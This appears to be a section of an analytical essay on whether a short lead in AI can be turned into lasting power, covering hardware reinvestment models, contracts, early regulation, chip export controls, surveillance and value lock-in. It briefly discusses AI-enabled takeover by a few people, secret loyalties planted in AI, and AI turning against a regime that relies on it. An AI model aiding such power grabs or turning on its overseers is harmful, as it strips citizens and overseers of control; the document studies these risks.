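The people who control a powerful AI may find it much easier to take over their own country than a foreign one. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system strong enough to dominate other states would give the few people in charge of it a similar advantage over their fellow citizens. A less powerful system could be enough at home, because plotters would not need to overcome nuclear deterrence. Nuclear weapons deter foreign governments but do not protect a country from its own president, who in the United States already has the authority to order their use.

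Plotters who fail to seize power at home may also go to prison, but a government that fails to disarm a nuclear power may lose its cities. A coup can succeed if undecided officers join the side that seems to be winning. A British submarine commander who has lost contact with London has written instructions from the prime minister, so he doesn't have to guess which side is winning.

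## Can power gained during a short lead outlast it?

Nearly every plan discussed so far has to succeed before followers catch up, but some gains last after they do. Suppose a company with a four-month lead wins a ten-year contract to run a country's tax system. In the fifth month a rival has an equally good model, but the company still has the contract, the payments and a tax office whose staff are trained on its software.

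The main gains that could outlast a short lead are hardware, long contracts, favourable laws, control of supplies that others need, and tools for watching and coercing people. These can also be lost if hardware wears out, customers leave, legislators repeal laws or soldiers stop obeying.

### Turning revenue into hardware

A better model attracts customers, and its developer can spend their payments on chips and data centres. Rivals can copy the model much faster than they can build the data centres. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study, Sytsma (2026) cites construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip factories and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres, and on that basis assumes that a hardware gap, left to itself, halves every two to seven years. A hardware advantage bought during a four-month lead could therefore last for years.

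But a rival with enough money can buy hardware without ever having led. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by 2024 it had 100,000 advanced chips running in Memphis, before any of its models had led the field. Profits from one lead don't guarantee the next either. Intel made the world's most advanced processors for decades and spent heavily on new factories, yet it fell behind the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in the late 2010s.

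### When a lead grows by itself

Sytsma asks when this kind of reinvestment turns a temporary lead into a permanent one. He defines a decisive economic advantage as one where the income gap between two blocs keeps widening and the follower can't realistically restore the balance. This definition covers only income, and Sytsma leaves open whether the richer bloc could dominate the other politically or militarily.

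His model follows the gap in the quality of the two blocs' AI, x, and the gap in how widely they use it, z. When hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial head start is over, the gaps change each year by

change in x = λx·x + β·z

change in z = ρ·x + λz·z.

The two λ terms show what each gap does by itself, and a negative value means that it shrinks as followers copy and catch up. β is how much the leader's AI improves through wider use, and ρ is how much better AI encourages wider use. If both λ terms are negative, the lead fades when

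β × ρ < λx × λz

and grows without limit when β × ρ is larger. In one of Sytsma's examples, both gaps shrink at a rate of 0.25 a year, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The left side is 0.005 and the right side 0.0625, so the lead fades. In another, the gaps shrink at 0.2 a year but β and ρ are both 0.9. That gives 0.81 against 0.04, and the lead grows even though followers are copying. If λx is positive, meaning that better AI speeds up AI research by itself, the lead grows whatever the other values.

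A shortage of chips limits how widely the leader can use its AI. The shortage can also protect the leader if it is the richer bloc, because it can buy more hardware, use its AI more widely, learn from that use and become richer still.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He used a 100-fold income gap within 20 years as a marker of extreme dominance. To reach it, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. The ranges in the table show the difference between slow and fast investment.

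| Head start | Lead fades | Gap grows but stays below 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 34–38% | 39–46% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 27–33% | 45–53% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 23–34% | 46–57% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 16–21% | 58–62% |

In Sytsma's equations, any gap above zero grows if the feedback is strong enough. A longer head start only makes the gap extreme sooner, so a head start eight times as long hardly changes whether the lead fades. If the equations are right, Sacks and Graylin are wrong to dismiss a lead because it is short.

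The percentages are a poor guide to how likely this is, though. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so he already assumed in about five of every eight runs that better AI speeds up its own progress. Those runs account for 96% of the cases that reached a 100-fold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 other runs, only 82 reached that gap, nearly all of them through reinvestment in hardware. Sytsma warns against reading the results as forecasts.

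Sytsma may also have set the copying rate too low. Even at his fastest rate, a gap in AI quality takes 2.3 years to halve, while Gan's diffusion rate of 10.6% a month would halve it in under seven months. In the second example, Gan's rate would raise the right side of the inequality from 0.04 to about 0.25, and about 60% of Sytsma's random pairs of β and ρ would then be too weak for the lead to grow. Nobody has measured either rate directly.

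The extreme gaps also take a long time to appear. In a newsletter article also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives a median of about ten years where AI speeds up its own progress and 14.5 years where it doesn't. Followers could respond in that time. When he let them act once the leader was five times as rich, the strongest response, cutting the leader off from advanced chips and the supplies it needs to expand, prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the slower cases but only 12% of the faster ones. A follower that is five times poorer, and may buy its own chips from the leader's allies, would struggle to do this.

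Leaders can also fall behind because of their own accidents. Sytsma assumes that the AI works reliably, whereas RAND's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* expects repeated accidents and argues that firms and countries well prepared for them could overtake the early leaders. Even a modest advantage in resilience could compound over time, just as a lead can.

### Contracts and dependence

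A customer that has reorganised its work around one supplier may stay after a better product appears, because leaving means retraining staff, moving data and repeating security checks. In July 2020 the British government ordered telecoms companies to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from their 5G networks. Although it considered Huawei a security risk, it gave the companies more than seven years, until the end of 2027. An AI system that assesses tax returns or schedules hospital operations could be as hard to replace.

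Users who only send text to a model and read the reply can leave much more easily. Software developers who use OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, can switch by changing one setting. According to Mozilla, Google received the most requests there for 51 weeks until DeepSeek overtook it on 3 August 2026. Half the developers in Mozilla's survey used both open and closed models, so many of them already had an alternative.

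Open-weight models have a much larger share of AI use than of revenue. Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue estimated in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025) that closed models handled about 80% of the text passing through OpenRouter, at about six times the price of open ones. Those figures imply that closed models received about 96% of the spending.

Their share has probably fallen since. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter were open-weight. But open models' share of revenue is smaller than their share of use because they charge less. Mozilla found an open model that scored two points below Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index at 30% of the price. If all open models were that cheap, they would have to process 77% of the text to earn half the money, and some of that money would go to companies that only host the models.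 OpenRouter's figures also leave out customers who buy directly from a developer, as large companies and governments often do, and closed providers supply the security and privacy certifications those customers need.

These figures matter for power because revenue pays for the next data centre. The leading company has changed every few weeks, so no single company has collected all the revenue. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have stayed at or near the front throughout, and each has kept customers while another's model was ahead. Short leads may therefore entrench a small group of companies more than any single company.

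### Rules written early

When a technology is new, legislators rely on advice from the few people who understand it, many of whom work for the leading companies. Those companies can propose rules that suit them, such as a licence that large firms can easily afford and small ones cannot. Such a rule stays in force until enough legislators vote to repeal it, even if everyone has had the technology for years.

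Rules about access could also make a temporary lead routine. A 2026 American executive order set up a voluntary framework that gives the federal government access to certain frontier models up to 30 days before their release. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) proposes going further by placing defence officials inside AI companies to watch for important new capabilities. The armed forces would then negotiate a period of exclusive use before public release, and the government would compensate the company for lost sales.

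Elbaum is worried about China, whose companies can start distilling a model within days of its release. Since developers release new models every four to six months, he expects the American military to be moving to the next one by the time its rivals have copied the last. The same arrangement would keep the military permanently ahead of Congress, the courts and the press, whichever company had the best model. A delay of a few weeks wouldn't matter much if the new capability was reading contracts, but it could matter a great deal if it was forging orders or breaking into networks.

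Early rules can also fail. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and limited most exported software to keys short enough for outsiders to break. American companies complained that they were losing foreign customers, researchers published methods anyway, and the government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000. Mozilla reports that Washington considered a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would have protected closed providers from their cheapest competitors, but by then many American developers were using the models it would have outlawed.

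### Supplies that others need

The leader may control something that followers need to catch up, which for AI is mainly advanced chips. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei argued for withholding them from China. He expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything to require millions of chips and most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, he argued, both it and the United States would have such AI, and China might pull ahead by devoting more of its talent and industry to military uses. Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a time.

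Amodei wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can help build better AI, but he said it was unclear whether the American position would last. In Gan's equations, faster research on both sides would not lengthen the lag, so Amodei's argument depends on chip controls to slow the follower.

Anthropic's *2028* turns this into a policy programme and describes two futures. In the first, the United States enforces its chip controls, stops distillation and promotes American AI abroad. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, so China doesn't match the best 2028 models until 2029 or 2030. The lead attracts allies, customers and scientists, who help to extend it. In the second, China gets enough chips and copies enough abilities from American models to stay only a few months behind. Its government adopts AI faster, and Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap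 data centres to much of the world, which gives Beijing lasting influence over the countries that depend on them.

Anthropic would benefit from the policies it advocates whether or not they protected democracy. It wants the government to restrict its competitors' access to chips, outlaw the copying of its models and help American companies sell abroad. In its preferred future, a few American companies lead the world, and Anthropic would presumably be one of them.

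Some of the paper's evidence is easier to check than its motives, such as an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans, which projects that Huawei will produce 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In the paper's second scenario, China gains influence through adoption and infrastructure even though its models are slightly worse. This undercuts the paper's emphasis on having the best models, because it implies that a country could entrench its power without leading.

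Control of a supply has often been temporary. Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled textile workers in the eighteenth century. Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English mill, sailed to America in 1789 anyway and had a cotton mill running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. Modern chip factories are harder to reproduce because they need machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, and no single engineer could carry the knowledge abroad. Even so, using this kind of power can quickly drive customers to look for other suppliers, as happened when China cut off rare earths in 2010.

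### Trying to lengthen the lead in late 2026

The United States first tried the measures Anthropic wanted within months. American export law had covered selling chips but not renting them remotely, and Anthropic cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Tom's Hardware reports that the Department of Commerce has since tightened the rules on such rentals, after a scandal involving Nvidia and the company Megaspeed. Data centres in the region now have spare capacity, while Z.ai is behind schedule with its next model.

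Companies acted against distillation at the same time. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and developers increasingly hide their models' chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before answering. Copying this reasoning teaches a weaker model more than copying only the answers. DeepSeek is reportedly having trouble with these defences, although several Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depended on distillation.

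The measured lags had not grown by early December, but any effect of the rules should show up by the middle of 2027. A longer lag by then would not prove that the rules caused it, since American companies might also have sped up.

The trial has already shown that a company can lengthen a lead by hiding its model's reasoning and blocking suspicious accounts, but only a government can stop a data centre in another country from renting out its chips. The Commerce rules protect every American developer equally, so they may widen the gap between the two countries without helping any American company stay ahead of the others.

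The rules also give Chinese companies a stronger reason to stop depending on American chips. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's processors and rewriting its software to run on them. For now, that means accepting much weaker chips. Based on figures in Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's Rubin R200 performs roughly 17 to 25 times as many low-precision operations per second as Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT. If Huawei eventually closes that gap, with DeepSeek and others as guaranteed customers, the United States will have gained a few years of advantage but lost a way to pressure China.

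### Surveillance and the obedience problem

A government could use a short lead to identify its opponents before they have comparable tools, as in the earlier example of the party that jails the opposition's organisers. The cameras, databases and police files remain when the lead ends, and an opposition party with an excellent open-weight model still can't turn off the cameras or get its leaders out of prison. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, China, where the security services combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications. It says China has sold similar technology to other authoritarian governments.

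Surveillance has not always been enough to keep a regime in power. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and well over 150,000 informants in a country of 16 million. On 9 October some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the government. The Stasi knew about the march, and armed police and soldiers were waiting. But the regime had too few people willing to act on what it knew, and nobody gave the order to stop the march by force. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

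Anthropic and Forethought both warn that AI could remove that weakness by replacing the enforcers too. That advantage, like a secret loyalty planted during the lead, would remain after others caught up.

Replacing enforcers would protect a regime from disobedience, but regimes also end because their founders die and can't make their successors keep the same aims. Francisco Franco, the dictator of Spain, named Prince Juan Carlos as his successor in 1969 to preserve his system. Franco died in November 1975, and by June 1977 Spain had held free elections with the new king's support.

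In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI would make it possible to store a detailed description of somebody's values digitally, perhaps as an AI system that could answer questions about what that person would want. Error-correcting codes, which detect and repair damaged data, could keep the description exact for as long as anyone maintained it, and copies in many places would protect it from fires and sabotage. AI systems that shared those values could then run an institution without growing old, tired or disillusioned. They conclude that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer, unless a worldwide catastrophe or the deliberate action of others stopped it.

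The second exception matters most for a short lead. Stored values don't decay, but a stronger neighbour could still defeat the regime that holds them, and several months' advantage over its own citizens would not protect it from other states. The argument also requires AI that reliably keeps the values it starts with, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. Without that guarantee, a regime that handed its police and army to AI would risk the AI turning against it, as a disloyal general might.

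Most governments would also run this system on imported chips. A regime in a small country might outlast its founder and silence its opponents, yet still need replacement hardware from foreign suppliers every few years. Those suppliers could refuse to sell, or the governments that regulate them could block the sales.
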